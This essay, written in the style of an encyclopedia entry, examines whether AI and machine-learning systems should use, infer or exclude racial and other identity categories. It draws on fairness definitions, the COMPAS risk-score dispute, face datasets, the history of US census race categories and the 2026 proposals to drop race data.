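# Race and other identity categories in AI systems: the dispute over including them

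## What identity categories do inside technical systems

An identity category, such as race, gender, disability or caste, sorts people into social groups. People who build software that ranks job applicants, scores loans or recognises faces have to decide whether to record these categories, let the system infer them, or keep them out. Much of the writing on that decision concerns race in the United States, where civil rights law gives organisations a reason to count people by race, though the history of slavery and segregation gives them reason to be uneasy about doing so.

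*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes a dilemma for designers. A system that ignores race still learns from records of a society in which race has affected where people live, what they earn and how often the police arrest them. Its decisions therefore reproduce those inequalities, and without racial data nobody can measure them. If the designer uses race, perhaps to correct those inequalities, the system depends on labels that people created in order to rank one another, and it handles them as ordinary facts about individuals. Benthall and Haynes say that this reifies race, meaning that it treats a category people made as if it were a natural thing.

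The two halves of the dilemma have different kinds of support. Whether a race-blind system produces racial disparities is a statistical question that anyone with the right records can check. The usual example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. It took no racial information as an input, yet it more often wrongly flagged Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend. Critics dispute what that difference means, but not that it occurred without race as an input. Whether using racial labels strengthens the idea that race is natural is a question about how people think and how institutions work. Benthall and Haynes use history and sociological theory to argue that it does. Their argument makes the claim plausible but does not show how large the effect would be for, say, one column of racial labels in a bank's audit file.

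In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe how the networking site LinkedIn checks its ranking systems for racial bias. They write that important biases would stay undetectable without data on race. But this data is sensitive, and it could leak or someone could later use it to discriminate. They accept that race is a social construct and measure it anyway, because the inequality attached to it is real.

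### Where a category can enter a system

"Blind to race" and "uses race" are rather coarse descriptions of real systems, because a category can enter at several points, and a designer can allow it at one and exclude it at another.

The most direct way to use an identity category is to make it an input to a prediction. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how a lender could apply different cut-offs to an existing credit score depending on the applicant's group, so that the category can change the decision about a particular person.

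LinkedIn keeps race out of the ranking and uses it only for auditing, in a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's performance separately for each group. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, which is too few for general testing, so the company estimates it. A formula combines each member's surname and location with tables from the 2010 census and returns probabilities over six categories. LinkedIn never assigns a member to a single race, so the audit might count someone as seven-tenths in one group and three-tenths in another. The company encrypts the estimates, decrypts only the totals and deletes the estimates after use.

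People can also attach identity categories to the examples from which a system learns. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace*, a dataset of 108,501 photographs of faces. For each face, they paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the person's race. If two or three workers agreed, the researchers treated their answer as correct. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded it if those workers also disagreed. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes the faces that people find hardest to classify, so racial boundaries look sharper in the finished dataset than they did to the workers.

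In other cases the system infers the category as an output. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether image generators depict some groups too rarely. It uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to sort each generated portrait into exactly one of five classes: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Because the people in the portraits do not exist, they have no ancestry or self-reported race, and the label can only record how the model classifies their appearance.

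Users also bring in categories through prompts, the text that tells a generative model what to produce, for example by asking for a picture of "a Latina doctor". *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) examines a related case, AI companions whose characters come coded with a race. Prompts can also contain proxies, such as names and dialect, that indicate group membership without stating it and would remain even if every racial word were deleted. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), 18 of 19 language models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. All 19 rated the same sentences as less professional in African American Vernacular English than in Standard American English.

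Using race "only for auditing" often means classifying people who never reported their race. Mucher and colleagues could audit the image generators only by having another model infer race, and LinkedIn can audit its rankings only by estimating race from names and places.

### Three definitions of fairness

Researchers who test predictions for fairness mostly share a notation. X stands for the facts about a person that a system may use. A is the protected attribute, the column that records membership in a group protected by discrimination law. Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the system's prediction or decision. For a lender, Y = 1 might mean that an applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 that the lender approves the loan. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is then the share of applicants in group 0 whose loans the lender approves.

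Benthall and Haynes list three common definitions:

- Fairness through unawareness: the decision makes no explicit use of A.
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Both groups receive loans at the same rate.
- Equality of opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). Among people who would repay, both groups receive loans at the same rate.

In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group 0 would repay their loans, compared with 30 in group 1, perhaps because members of group 1 have less family wealth to fall back on.

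| The lender's rule | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Repayers approved in group 0 (of 60) | Repayers approved in group 1 (of 30) | Definition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore A; use income and postcode | 55 | 20 | 48 (80%) | 18 (60%) | Unawareness |
| Approve the same share of each group | 40 | 40 | 36 (60%) | 27 (90%) | Demographic parity |
| Approve the same share of each group's repayers | 55 | 30 | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) | Equality of opportunity |

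The lender that ignores A still turns away 40% of the reliable applicants in group 1, compared with 20% in group 0, because postcode acts as a proxy for A. Hardt and colleagues call such overlaps redundant encodings and conclude that unawareness, or ignoring the protected attribute, is ineffective. To equalise approval rates, either overall or among applicants who would repay, this lender sets a separate cut-off for each group, which requires using A.

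Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, drawn partly from earlier work. First, given two groups of equal size, a lender could choose 40 people carefully from one and 40 at random from the other and still satisfy the definition. Second, parity rules out perfect prediction. A lender who knew exactly who would repay might approve 60 people in one group and 30 in the other, which would violate parity. They propose equality of opportunity because it avoids both problems.

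It does so by taking Y as given. Under the rule in the last row, group 0 still gets nearly twice as many loans, and the definition doesn't consider whether past discrimination caused the gap in repayment. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that situations which differ in how fair they seem can produce identical statistics for A, Y and Ŷ, so no test that uses only those statistics can distinguish them.

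A lender can satisfy unawareness without knowing anyone's group, but checking either of the other definitions requires knowing or estimating each person's group. Unawareness still has appeal. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), a paper on language models, argues that fairness research has been "too fixated" on treating groups identically, and *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that models held rigidly to identical treatment may make serious factual errors. The 2025 paper also concedes that, in the wrong situation, treating groups differently is unfair discrimination and makes differences between groups look rigid and legitimate.

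### What the column A records

Researchers rarely ask who assigned the identity labels in their data. The ProPublica journalists who found the racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates took each defendant's race from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked one of the journalists how the county had classified people, and he did not know. Police records may draw on a person's own statement, state files or an officer's impression, and the same person's recorded race can change from one record to the next. The field's best-known argument about racial error rates therefore relies on racial labels of unknown origin. Moss (2019), in *Translation Tutorial*, an outline for a conference session, wrote that the field seemed to be operating "entirely without a theory of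 race".

These critics draw mostly on sociological theory. They oppose essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature that explains what they are like. They see race as a social construction, a category that arose from history, law and power and has real effects, though biology does not fix it. Similarly, people could have drawn national borders elsewhere, but the borders still determine who may cross. Hanna and colleagues adopt the philosopher Ian Hacking's point that showing how a category came about also shows that it could have been different, which opens the way to demanding a change.

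People can reify a category without holding essentialist beliefs about it. An analyst who would reject racial essentialism may still write that race "raises the risk of default", when the cause is a history of exclusion from credit and housing. Hanna and colleagues report the same mistake in health research, where writers name race as the cause of a disparity that racial inequality produced.

The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant use the term "racial formation" for the process by which political struggle makes and remakes racial categories. This process consists of racial projects, which give race a meaning and also distribute resources along racial lines. Examples include segregation laws and civil rights statistics. In their terms, a racial project is racist if it creates or reproduces domination based on race, anti-racist if it undoes or resists that domination, and otherwise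 neither.

Software can be a racial project. Facebook used to sort US users by "ethnic affinity", inferred from the pages and posts they engaged with, and let advertisers target or exclude the resulting groups. ProPublica found that housing advertisers could use the feature to discriminate illegally. Benthall and Haynes judge that Facebook's own project was neither racist nor anti-racist, but that it enabled advertisers to pursue racist projects. The first part of that judgement seems generous, since Facebook itself offered the option to exclude groups. Their distinction between a platform's project and its users' projects is still useful, and they build a checklist on it. An analyst first asks whether the designers made the software blind to race, made it a racial project, or made it a tool for users' own racial projects. The analyst then asks whether the input data carry racial labels and,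 if so, whether people chose those labels or someone else assigned them. The last question is whether the system assigns race in its output or users read race into it.

Benthall and Haynes also explain why a constructed category predicts so much. Institutions assign people to races, then sort them into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. The groups have different opportunities and end up with different outcomes, which seem to confirm that the races differ. This cycle would produce a strong correlation between race and loan default, so the correlation is not evidence for essentialism.

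### Where the US labels came from

The categories in American datasets descend from the federal census. The first census, in 1790, divided people by freedom as well as colour, counting free white males aged 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. The Naturalization Act of the same year offered citizenship only to a "free white person", and some racial bar to naturalisation lasted until 1952.

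Later censuses repeatedly changed the labels for people of African descent. The 1870 and 1880 censuses counted people of mixed ancestry as "mulatto", and the 1890 census added "quadroon" for someone with one Black grandparent. The 1900 census used only "Negro". The 1910 and 1920 censuses restored "mulatto", and the 1930 census dropped it for good and applied the one-drop rule, under which any African ancestry made a person Black. Nothing about the people being counted had changed between 1920 and 1930 to explain the new label.

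Before 1960, US census takers generally decided a person's race by looking. After the 1950 census missed large numbers of non-white residents, and under pressure from the civil rights movement, the 1960 census began asking people to identify their own race. Hanna and colleagues interpret this as a move away from essentialism, perhaps one the Census Bureau made without noticing. Self-classified race (the box you tick) replaced observed race (what others take you to be), although the Bureau still decided which categories to offer.

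In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal statistics, issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, mainly to enforce the new civil rights laws. It gave every federal agency the same five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asian and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic Whites, and Hispanics. The government needed the categories of segregation to detect segregation's effects, but Benthall and Haynes argue that anti-discrimination law reified those categories in the process.

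The 1997 revision of the federal standards on race and ethnicity separated Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians, made "Hispanic or Latino" an ethnicity reported in a separate question, and allowed people to report more than one race, which they could first do on the 2000 census. The Census Bureau's *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation* reports that the quality of data on the race of Hispanic respondents declined, and that many people of Middle Eastern or North African descent did not see themselves in the White category, which was meant to include them.

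OMB (2024) therefore revised the standard again. The new version uses one combined question with seven equal categories. Five are the races of the 1997 standard (White, Black, Asian, Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native), "Hispanic or Latino" now has the same status as these, and "Middle Eastern or North African" is new. People may tick as many as apply. Most comments on the combined question favoured it, but some members of the public objected that Afro-Latino people would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and so would not be counted as Black. OMB describes its categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and says it is not trying to define race biologically, so the federal government's official position is now constructionist. Agencies have until March 2029 to comply, but Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* that the administration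 has since proposed that the census stop asking about race at all.

### From the census form to the dataset

The 1977 directive bound only federal agencies, but large companies, schools and charities also adopted its categories, which were therefore already in the data that machine learning researchers later used. Coritz and Marks explain in *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates* that the Census Bureau converts each answer to its race question into a numeric code, the format statistical programs expect in column A. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists Adult Census Income among the two datasets that fairness researchers use most. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) traces Adult to a 1994 census database, so its labels predate both revisions of the standard. The 2021 federal mortgage records analysed in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory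 Algorithms* (2025) follow the 1997 scheme, including its separate field for Hispanic ethnicity. Someone of Lebanese descent who ticked "White" on those forms may belong to a different category in data collected under the 2024 standard. Moss built his tutorial exercise around this problem, asking what a machine learning researcher should do when the census changes its labels between counts.

Kärkkäinen and Joo based the race labels in FairFace, a dataset of face images, on the Census Bureau's categories, but assigned them by appearance, a practice the census had stopped in 1960. They counted Latino as a race that can be "judged from the facial appearance", although the federal standard at the time held that Latino people could be of any race. They separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian groups because these looked distinct to them, and dropped Pacific Islanders and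 Native Americans because they found too few examples, which left seven groups.

*One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) found that a standard set of racial categories was emerging across face datasets. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) took seven categories from FairFace and similar collections and used a classifier to apply them to LAION-400M, a set of web images and captions that developers use to train image models. The classifier labelled almost 200 million figures of people that software had detected in about 108 million pictures. The researchers did this to trace the sources of bias in those models, and they restrict access to the labels. When two people labelled a sample of 648 images, their agreement on race was only 0.654 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels that a US agency standardised to enforce American civil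 rights law are now applied to photographs from the whole web, including many of people outside the United States.

### Five answers

Scholars, companies and activists have given five main answers to the dilemma. Some would leave race out of technical systems. Others would record it to find and correct discrimination. Hanna and colleagues would keep race but measure it as a social relation, choosing a measure that suits the kind of inequality under study. Others would replace racial categories with other measures, such as the groups that Benthall and Haynes would have an algorithm derive from patterns of segregation. Still others would refuse to be classified. Separate proposals, not tied to any one of these answers, would give the people whom a system classifies, and scholars from their communities, a say in the decision.

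Part of the disagreement is moral, about whether an institution may sort people by race even for a good purpose, and who has the standing to permit it. But much of it depends on facts. If proxies bring racial inequality into a system anyway, leaving race out does little except hide that inequality. If labels in a dataset become stereotypes, recording race does harm even when the purpose is to help. Replacing race with skin tone, income or neighbourhood works only if the substitute reflects the same injustices. Staying out of the data protects people only if the resulting systems don't work worse for them, and giving communities a say is worthwhile only if it changes what designers build.

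## The case for leaving race out

An institution can leave race out of its decisions and still keep a record of it. LinkedIn keeps race out of its rankings but estimates it for its audits, and hospitals that removed race from medical formulas still record their patients' race. American court cases have mostly been about the use of race in decisions. In 2026 the federal government also acted against keeping such records, which people need to check a system for bias.

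### Judging people as individuals

Defenders of the colour-blind principle hold that a person's race gives an institution no reason to treat them better or worse. Americans usually trace the principle to Justice John Marshall Harlan, who wrote that the US constitution "is color-blind" in his dissent from the 1896 Supreme Court ruling that upheld segregated railway carriages. The writer Coleman Hughes, in *The End of Race Politics* (2024), applies the principle to private life as well as public policy. He asks people to treat each other without regard to race, not to pretend that they cannot see it.

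The invented lender from the previous section, with 60 reliable applicants out of 100 in group 0 and 30 out of 100 in group 1, illustrates the case for colour-blindness. A model that took A as an input would learn this difference and mark down everyone in group 1, including the 30 reliable applicants, because of what others in their group had done. Equality of opportunity repairs some of the damage by setting a lower cut-off for group 1, but then two applicants with identical scores can get different answers because of their race. A defender of colour-blindness objects to both practices because they treat applicants differently by race. A colour-blind lender needs no theory about which groups have been wronged or when the wrong has been put right, and a later owner of the software cannot turn a correction into a penalty by changing the cut-off for one group.

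Some defend leaving race out on the principle that people should be treated as individuals. Critics reply that no predictive system does this. A credit score is already based on how other people with similar incomes and debts behaved. The defender can answer that race is a special case, because nobody chooses it and governments have used it to subordinate people. That seems right, but the rule then rests on the history of race, which is also why others want to measure race. The principle also does not address proxies for race, such as postcode.

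### Imprecise boxes

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race as a factor in university admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities must treat applicants as individuals, though applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives. He also called the racial categories "imprecise in many ways". He objected that "Asian" grouped South Asian and East Asian students together, so that enough of one could make up for a lack of the other, and that "Hispanic" was arbitrary or undefined. When a justice asked how the University of North Carolina classified applicants from Jordan, Iraq, Iran and Egypt, its lawyer did not know.

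Roberts argued that racial categories were poorly suited to the universities' stated purpose of assembling a diverse class. By the universities' measure, a class with 15% of its students from Mexico would be better than one with 10% from several Latin American countries.

*President Trump Can Stop Racial Profiling Immediately* (Early, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar complaint about all federal racial data. The 2024 federal standard defines the White category by descent from the "original peoples" of Europe and gives the English as an example, although the Angles arrived in Britain in the fifth century. The census counts Turks as White, though 97% of Turkey's land is in Asia. The government has moved Spaniards into "Hispanic or Latino", although they are Europeans. Census staff recode Brazilians into a leftover category, although 67% of them identify as Latino.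 The detailed coding has 6,676 groups, and those within the American Indian and Alaska Native category average 678 people each.

Some of these complaints are about drafting, and a better definition would answer them. Early's legal argument is weaker. He contends that the compulsory question breaks a ban on forcing people to disclose their religion, since Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks differ mainly in faith. But a person who writes "Croat" has only given a clue about their religion, not disclosed it.

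Census results offer evidence that the census's racial categories are unstable. Contreras (2026) reports in *Race questions face new fight ahead of 2030 Census* that the number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to changes in how it designed the question and processed the answers.

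### Philosophers who deny that races exist

Racial eliminativists argue that races do not exist, so a form cannot record them. Kwame Anthony Appiah set out this view in *The Uncompleted Argument* (1985), which criticizes an attempt by the Black American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois in 1897 to define a race chiefly by its members' common history. Appiah replied that the definition is circular, because you must already know which people in the past belonged to a race before you can say that two people share its history. Du Bois's account instead relies on common descent to identify a race's members, which brings back the biological idea of race he had tried to leave behind.

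In *Color Conscious* (1996), written with Amy Gutmann, Appiah argued from the meaning of the word "race" that "there are no races". Historically, people used the word for groups whose members inherit a shared set of physical, mental and moral traits, and geneticists have found no such groups. Richard Lewontin, for example, calculated in 1972 that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within local populations and only about 6% between the conventional races.

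In *Philosophy of Science and Race* (2002), Naomi Zack examined the possible biological bases for race, including geographical origin, visible traits, genes and family descent, and found that none of them yields the familiar racial groups. Grouping people by skin colour, for instance, would put many southern Indians with West Africans.

The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer disagreed with Appiah in *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2014), arguing that the five races of the 1997 federal standard correspond to five clusters that geneticists find when they sort people by ancestry. The match is rough, because the cluster that includes Europeans also includes much of South Asia, whose people the census counts as Asian. Spencer does not attribute to these clusters the mental or moral traits that Appiah thought the word "race" implied, so the two philosophers partly disagree about what the word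 has to mean.

### Lists of names, and the French rule

Racial and religious records can also outlast the governments that made them. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion, and the German occupiers used these registers to find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died. In March 1943, resistance members set fire to Amsterdam's registry to destroy the cards. In 1942, US census staff tabulated where Japanese Americans lived, block by block, for the army officers planning their removal from the West Coast. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the Census Bureau had also handed over names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Deleting names reduces the danger but does not eliminate it, since the army could use the block totals.

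The Paris police compiled a card file of Jews in 1940 and used it in round-ups. France's 1958 constitution promises equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion, and a 1978 data protection law forbids organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as when the person consents. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made it easier to collect such data for studies of diversity and discrimination. The Council held that these studies could use objective data but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. Defenders of the French position say that the Republic deals with citizens, and that a state which counted its Black and Arab residents would teach everyone to see them as separate peoples.

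French researchers have found ways to study discrimination within these limits. The national survey *Trajectories and Origins* records the birthplace and nationality of respondents and their parents. This misses immigrants' grandchildren, so the second edition also asked about grandparents. In 2016 the Defender of Rights, France's equality watchdog, surveyed more than 5,000 people about police checks. Of the young men who said that others saw them as Arab or Black, 80% reported a check in the previous five years, compared with 16% of other respondents. The French rule did not prevent this finding, but the watchdog reached it by asking how others perceived respondents' race.

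### The American proposals of 2026

American conservatives had already challenged the use of racial categories in government policy. *Race-Conscious Data* (Lin, 2026), a critical study of colour-blind politics, quotes Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy plan. The plan included a proposed ban on racial classifications in employment, on the grounds that they push people into categories that "do not fully reflect their racial and ethnic heritage". In his 2025 inaugural address, President Trump promised a "colorblind and merit-based" society. Three months later he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, under which a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even unintended ones. Employers' racial statistics are a main source of evidence in such cases, so the order also weakened the reason for collecting them.

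Early argues that racial data enables racial preferences, and the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Trump's budget director Russell Vought, made the same argument in May. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) quotes the think tank's paper, which calls the federal categories the foundation of "state-sanctioned racism". The think tank argued that diversity offices cannot set racial targets, and states cannot defend racially drawn districts in court, unless an official scheme classifies people by race. If preferences are wrong and cannot operate without the data, then removing the data prevents them more reliably than trusting each institution to abstain.

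In April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Louisiana v. Callais* on a congressional map in which Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black district. According to Talking Points Memo, the decision eroded the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in elections, which had given states a legal reason to use detailed racial counts when drawing districts. But demand for those counts has not fallen, and mapmakers seeking partisan advantage use them more than before.

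On 21 July the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, voted 2–1 to propose ending the rules that require employers to report the race and sex of their workers. Those reports cover about 50 million employees, according to *Race, Race, Go Away* (Starr, 2026).

The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), published on 10 September, would bar questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The Bureau argues on constitutional grounds that the census exists to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, so the count "should be colorblind" and free of distortion by "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". Contreras summarises its practical reasons, which are that a shorter form might persuade more people to respond and that existing government records could supply some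 of the information. Starr finds a broader argument in the official statements on the census and the employment reports, which cite "substantial doubts" about the meaning of racial categories and call them "arbitrary" and liable to "promote stereotyping".

These reasons do not all support the same policy. The constitutional reason would justify removing any question that apportionment does not need, including age and sex, but the proposal bars only questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The complaint about arbitrary categories would apply equally to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual sample survey, but the proposal still allows questions about race there. Saving people time is a modest reason for ending a question that has appeared in some form on every census since 1790.

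Neither proposal had become final by mid-November. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 comments on the census rule by the 2 November deadline, most of them opposed, though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. An outside analysis of 52,424 earlier comments put opposition at 86%. Because people choose whether to comment, these figures are weak evidence of public opinion. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics for 2030 by 1 April 2027, and Congress has the final say. Wang notes that the proposal will probably face lawsuits and that a president who takes office in 2029 could reverse it. The White House has moved the deadline for adopting the 2024 racial categories from March to September 2029, and the 2027 American Community Survey will still use the 1997 categories.

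### Missing denominators

A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the population. If 300 Black residents of a county die of heart disease in a year, the rate is 300 per 100,000 if 100,000 Black people live there, and 200 per 100,000 if 150,000 do. The number of deaths comes from death certificates, but the size of the population comes from the census. Black Americans die of heart disease at a rate 21% higher than White Americans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data*. Without population counts by race, nobody could make that comparison or see whether the gap was closing. The Census Bureau has conceded part of this, writing in a filing that the rule "deteriorates the accuracy" of mortality, cancer and poverty rates. Twenty-six senators quote the filing in a letter included in the Office of Senator Angus King's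 *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (2026).

New Jersey provides a small precedent. It left race off its birth and death certificates in 1962, and national statisticians had to exclude the state from their racial tables for that year and the next.

The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026), which represent American demographers, doubt that the Bureau's substitutes would work. The American Community Survey reaches only a sample of households, which statisticians correct using census totals. If Hispanic people make up 8% of a survey's respondents in a county where the census counted 16%, each Hispanic answer gets roughly double weight. Without the census figure, statisticians can't tell how far the sample is off. Administrative records often lack race, or contain what a nurse, teacher or police officer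 decided on sight. Relying on them would partly undo the Bureau's 1960 move to self-classified race. People who object to the state classifying citizens by race have more reason to object when an official chooses the category, and linking these records would still leave the government with racial data on identifiable people.

Without a race question in the 2030 census, software auditors would also lose a source of current data. LinkedIn uses census tables to estimate its members' race, and companies that use this method would be comparing their members with increasingly outdated population figures.

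### Racial data from colleges

The administration is demanding more racial data from universities while it tries to end these collections. *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges* (Garcia, 2026) describes a new mandate for colleges to report the test scores, grades and family incomes of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students, broken down by race and sex. Starr thinks both policies aim to stop minorities from getting what the administration regards as unfair preferences, and he accuses it of lacking even minimal consistency.

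The administration's best answer is in a memorandum Trump signed in August 2025, before Starr wrote. Trump complained that there was too little data to show whether universities had stopped using race, and that they might be using hidden proxies for it. On this view, the government collects racial data where it suspects illegal discrimination and does not need it elsewhere.

That answer is coherent, but auditors make the same argument for recording race. A regulator needs data on applicants' race to find out whether a university secretly favours Black applicants, just as it does to find out whether an employer secretly rejects them. And if "Asian" is too arbitrary a label for an employer's annual report, it is also too arbitrary for a comparison of test scores. The administration's opponents are not wholly consistent either. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Kahlenberg in The New York Times*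 (2026) reports that Democratic states sued in March over the demand for colleges' racial data. Both parties seem to judge the collection of racial data largely by who will use it.

### From "arbitrary" to "drop it"

Sociologists who see race as a social construction agree that people could have drawn the lines elsewhere, and so does the White House budget office. Early takes this as grounds for abolition, but that step depends on an ambiguity in the word "arbitrary". It can mean that nothing in nature fixed a boundary, or that little depends on it. Constructionists claim the first, and they add that a great deal depends on the boundary because employers, lenders and police have acted on it.

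Astrology is false, but if employers refused to hire Scorpios, labour statisticians would need to record birthdays. The refusal would be unjust partly because astrology is false. In *Don’t let the Census stop measuring race*, the public health scientist Norton (2026) reasons similarly about race, which she says has "no inherent biological meaning" but still affects people's health because society sorts them by it. Appiah's position allows such records. He denies that races exist but accepts that racial identities do, since people apply the labels to themselves and one another and act on them. A census that asks people to identify themselves records those identities, so its tables can be accurate even if he is right about races.

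Imprecise racial labels do different harm in decisions and in audits. Roberts objected to their use in university admissions, where a crude label can put a particular applicant at a disadvantage. In an audit, a crude label mostly hides differences within a group. Suppose that a lender approves 90 of 100 Chinese American applicants, 50 of 100 Hmong applicants and 70 of 100 white applicants. The "Asian" approval rate is then 70%, the same as the white rate, so an auditor comparing the two would find nothing wrong. The remedy is a finer label, which is why the 2024 standard added "Middle Eastern or North African", the group that the university's lawyer could not place. The Census Bureau kept the less precise categories when it dropped its plan to adopt the 2024 ones in the 2027 American Community Survey. Early is right that finer labels have limits, because a group of 678 people will produce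 too few loan applications for an auditor to compare.

The argument that racial categories are arbitrary doesn't by itself justify leaving race out. It also needs the premise that recording race does more to entrench the categories, or invite abuse, than to help anyone detect unequal treatment. The wartime registers are real evidence for that premise. Alternatively, someone may hold that a state should not sort its citizens by race at all, even if geneticists vindicated every category on the form. This is close to the French view. A government that adopts it has to accept, as the American demographers point out, that it cannot check whether its own colour-blind policies treat people alike.

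## The case for recording race to find and correct discrimination

The demographers' complaint about a colour-blind census applies equally to a bank or a hospital. Supporters of recording race add that so many other columns in a software system's data correlate with race that deleting the race column does little to prevent unequal treatment and removes the means of detecting it.

### Why deleting the column doesn't delete the information

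Suppose that 1,000 people from group 0 and 1,000 from group 1 apply for loans. One postcode is home to 80% of the applicants from group 0 and 20% of those from group 1. The lender approves everyone who lives there and nobody else, so it approves 800 people from group 0 and 200 from group 1. If the lender never recorded group membership, its file shows 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals, and nobody can calculate either group's approval rate from it.

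The postcode still carries most of the missing information. Anyone who knew how the town was segregated could correctly guess an applicant's group from the postcode 80% of the time. Dropping the postcode as well would not help much, because a model can combine weaker proxies. If three other facts about an applicant each point to the right group 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. A model with hundreds of columns can use many such combinations, and it will tend to learn them in training if group membership correlates with repayment in the lender's past records.

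A careful lender might try to find and remove the proxies, but measuring how closely a postcode tracks race requires data on race. Some proxies, such as income, also bear on whether a person can repay, and the lender needs data on race to see how much of the gap remains among applicants with the same income. The 60-point gap does not prove that the lender did anything wrong, since the postcode might predict repayment. But it gives a regulator a reason to ask whether the postcode does, and whether another rule would predict repayment equally well with a smaller gap.

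### COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants using 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported in 2016 that race is not among the questions. Some of them are plausible proxies for race, such as whether one of the defendant's parents was ever in jail or prison.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how journalists tested the program. They obtained the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended in the following two years. The defendants' racial labels came from the county sheriff's office. Benthall and Haynes note that these labels were black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, with 343 cases marked "Other". The program's predictions of reoffending were right 61% of the time, and its errors differed between Black and white defendants.

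| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled lower risk | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended | 59% | 63% |

ProPublica relied on the top two rows. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied with the bottom one: a "higher risk" label meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, so the scores were not biased. Both sides had the arithmetic right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the three rows are tied together. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, V the share of flagged people who reoffend, and M the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. Then:

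share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a program flags go on to reoffend, and the program misses 40% of those who reoffend. If half of one group reoffends, the program wrongly flags 40% of that group's non-reoffenders. If 40% of the other group reoffends, it wrongly flags about 27% of that group's non-reoffenders. In the Broward data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no imperfect score could have made all three rates equal for both groups.

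Those reoffending rates may also be unreliable. The journalists counted a new arrest as reoffending, and the county's records include only local charges. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the data overstate how often Black defendants reoffend, by an amount that can't be calculated from the data alone. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) therefore suggests that COMPAS may reflect racial bias in the justice system without adding its own.

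Researchers still disagree about whether the COMPAS score adds racial bias of its own. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three methods of causal inference and estimated a racial bias of between 12% and 19% in the COMPAS dataset, holding the other recorded variables constant. An earlier attempt to reconstruct the secret COMPAS formula found that ProPublica's analysis had wrongly assumed a linear relationship between age and the score, and that after correcting for this the score need not depend on race. Causal estimates of this kind depend on which variables are included, and here researchers also lack the formula.

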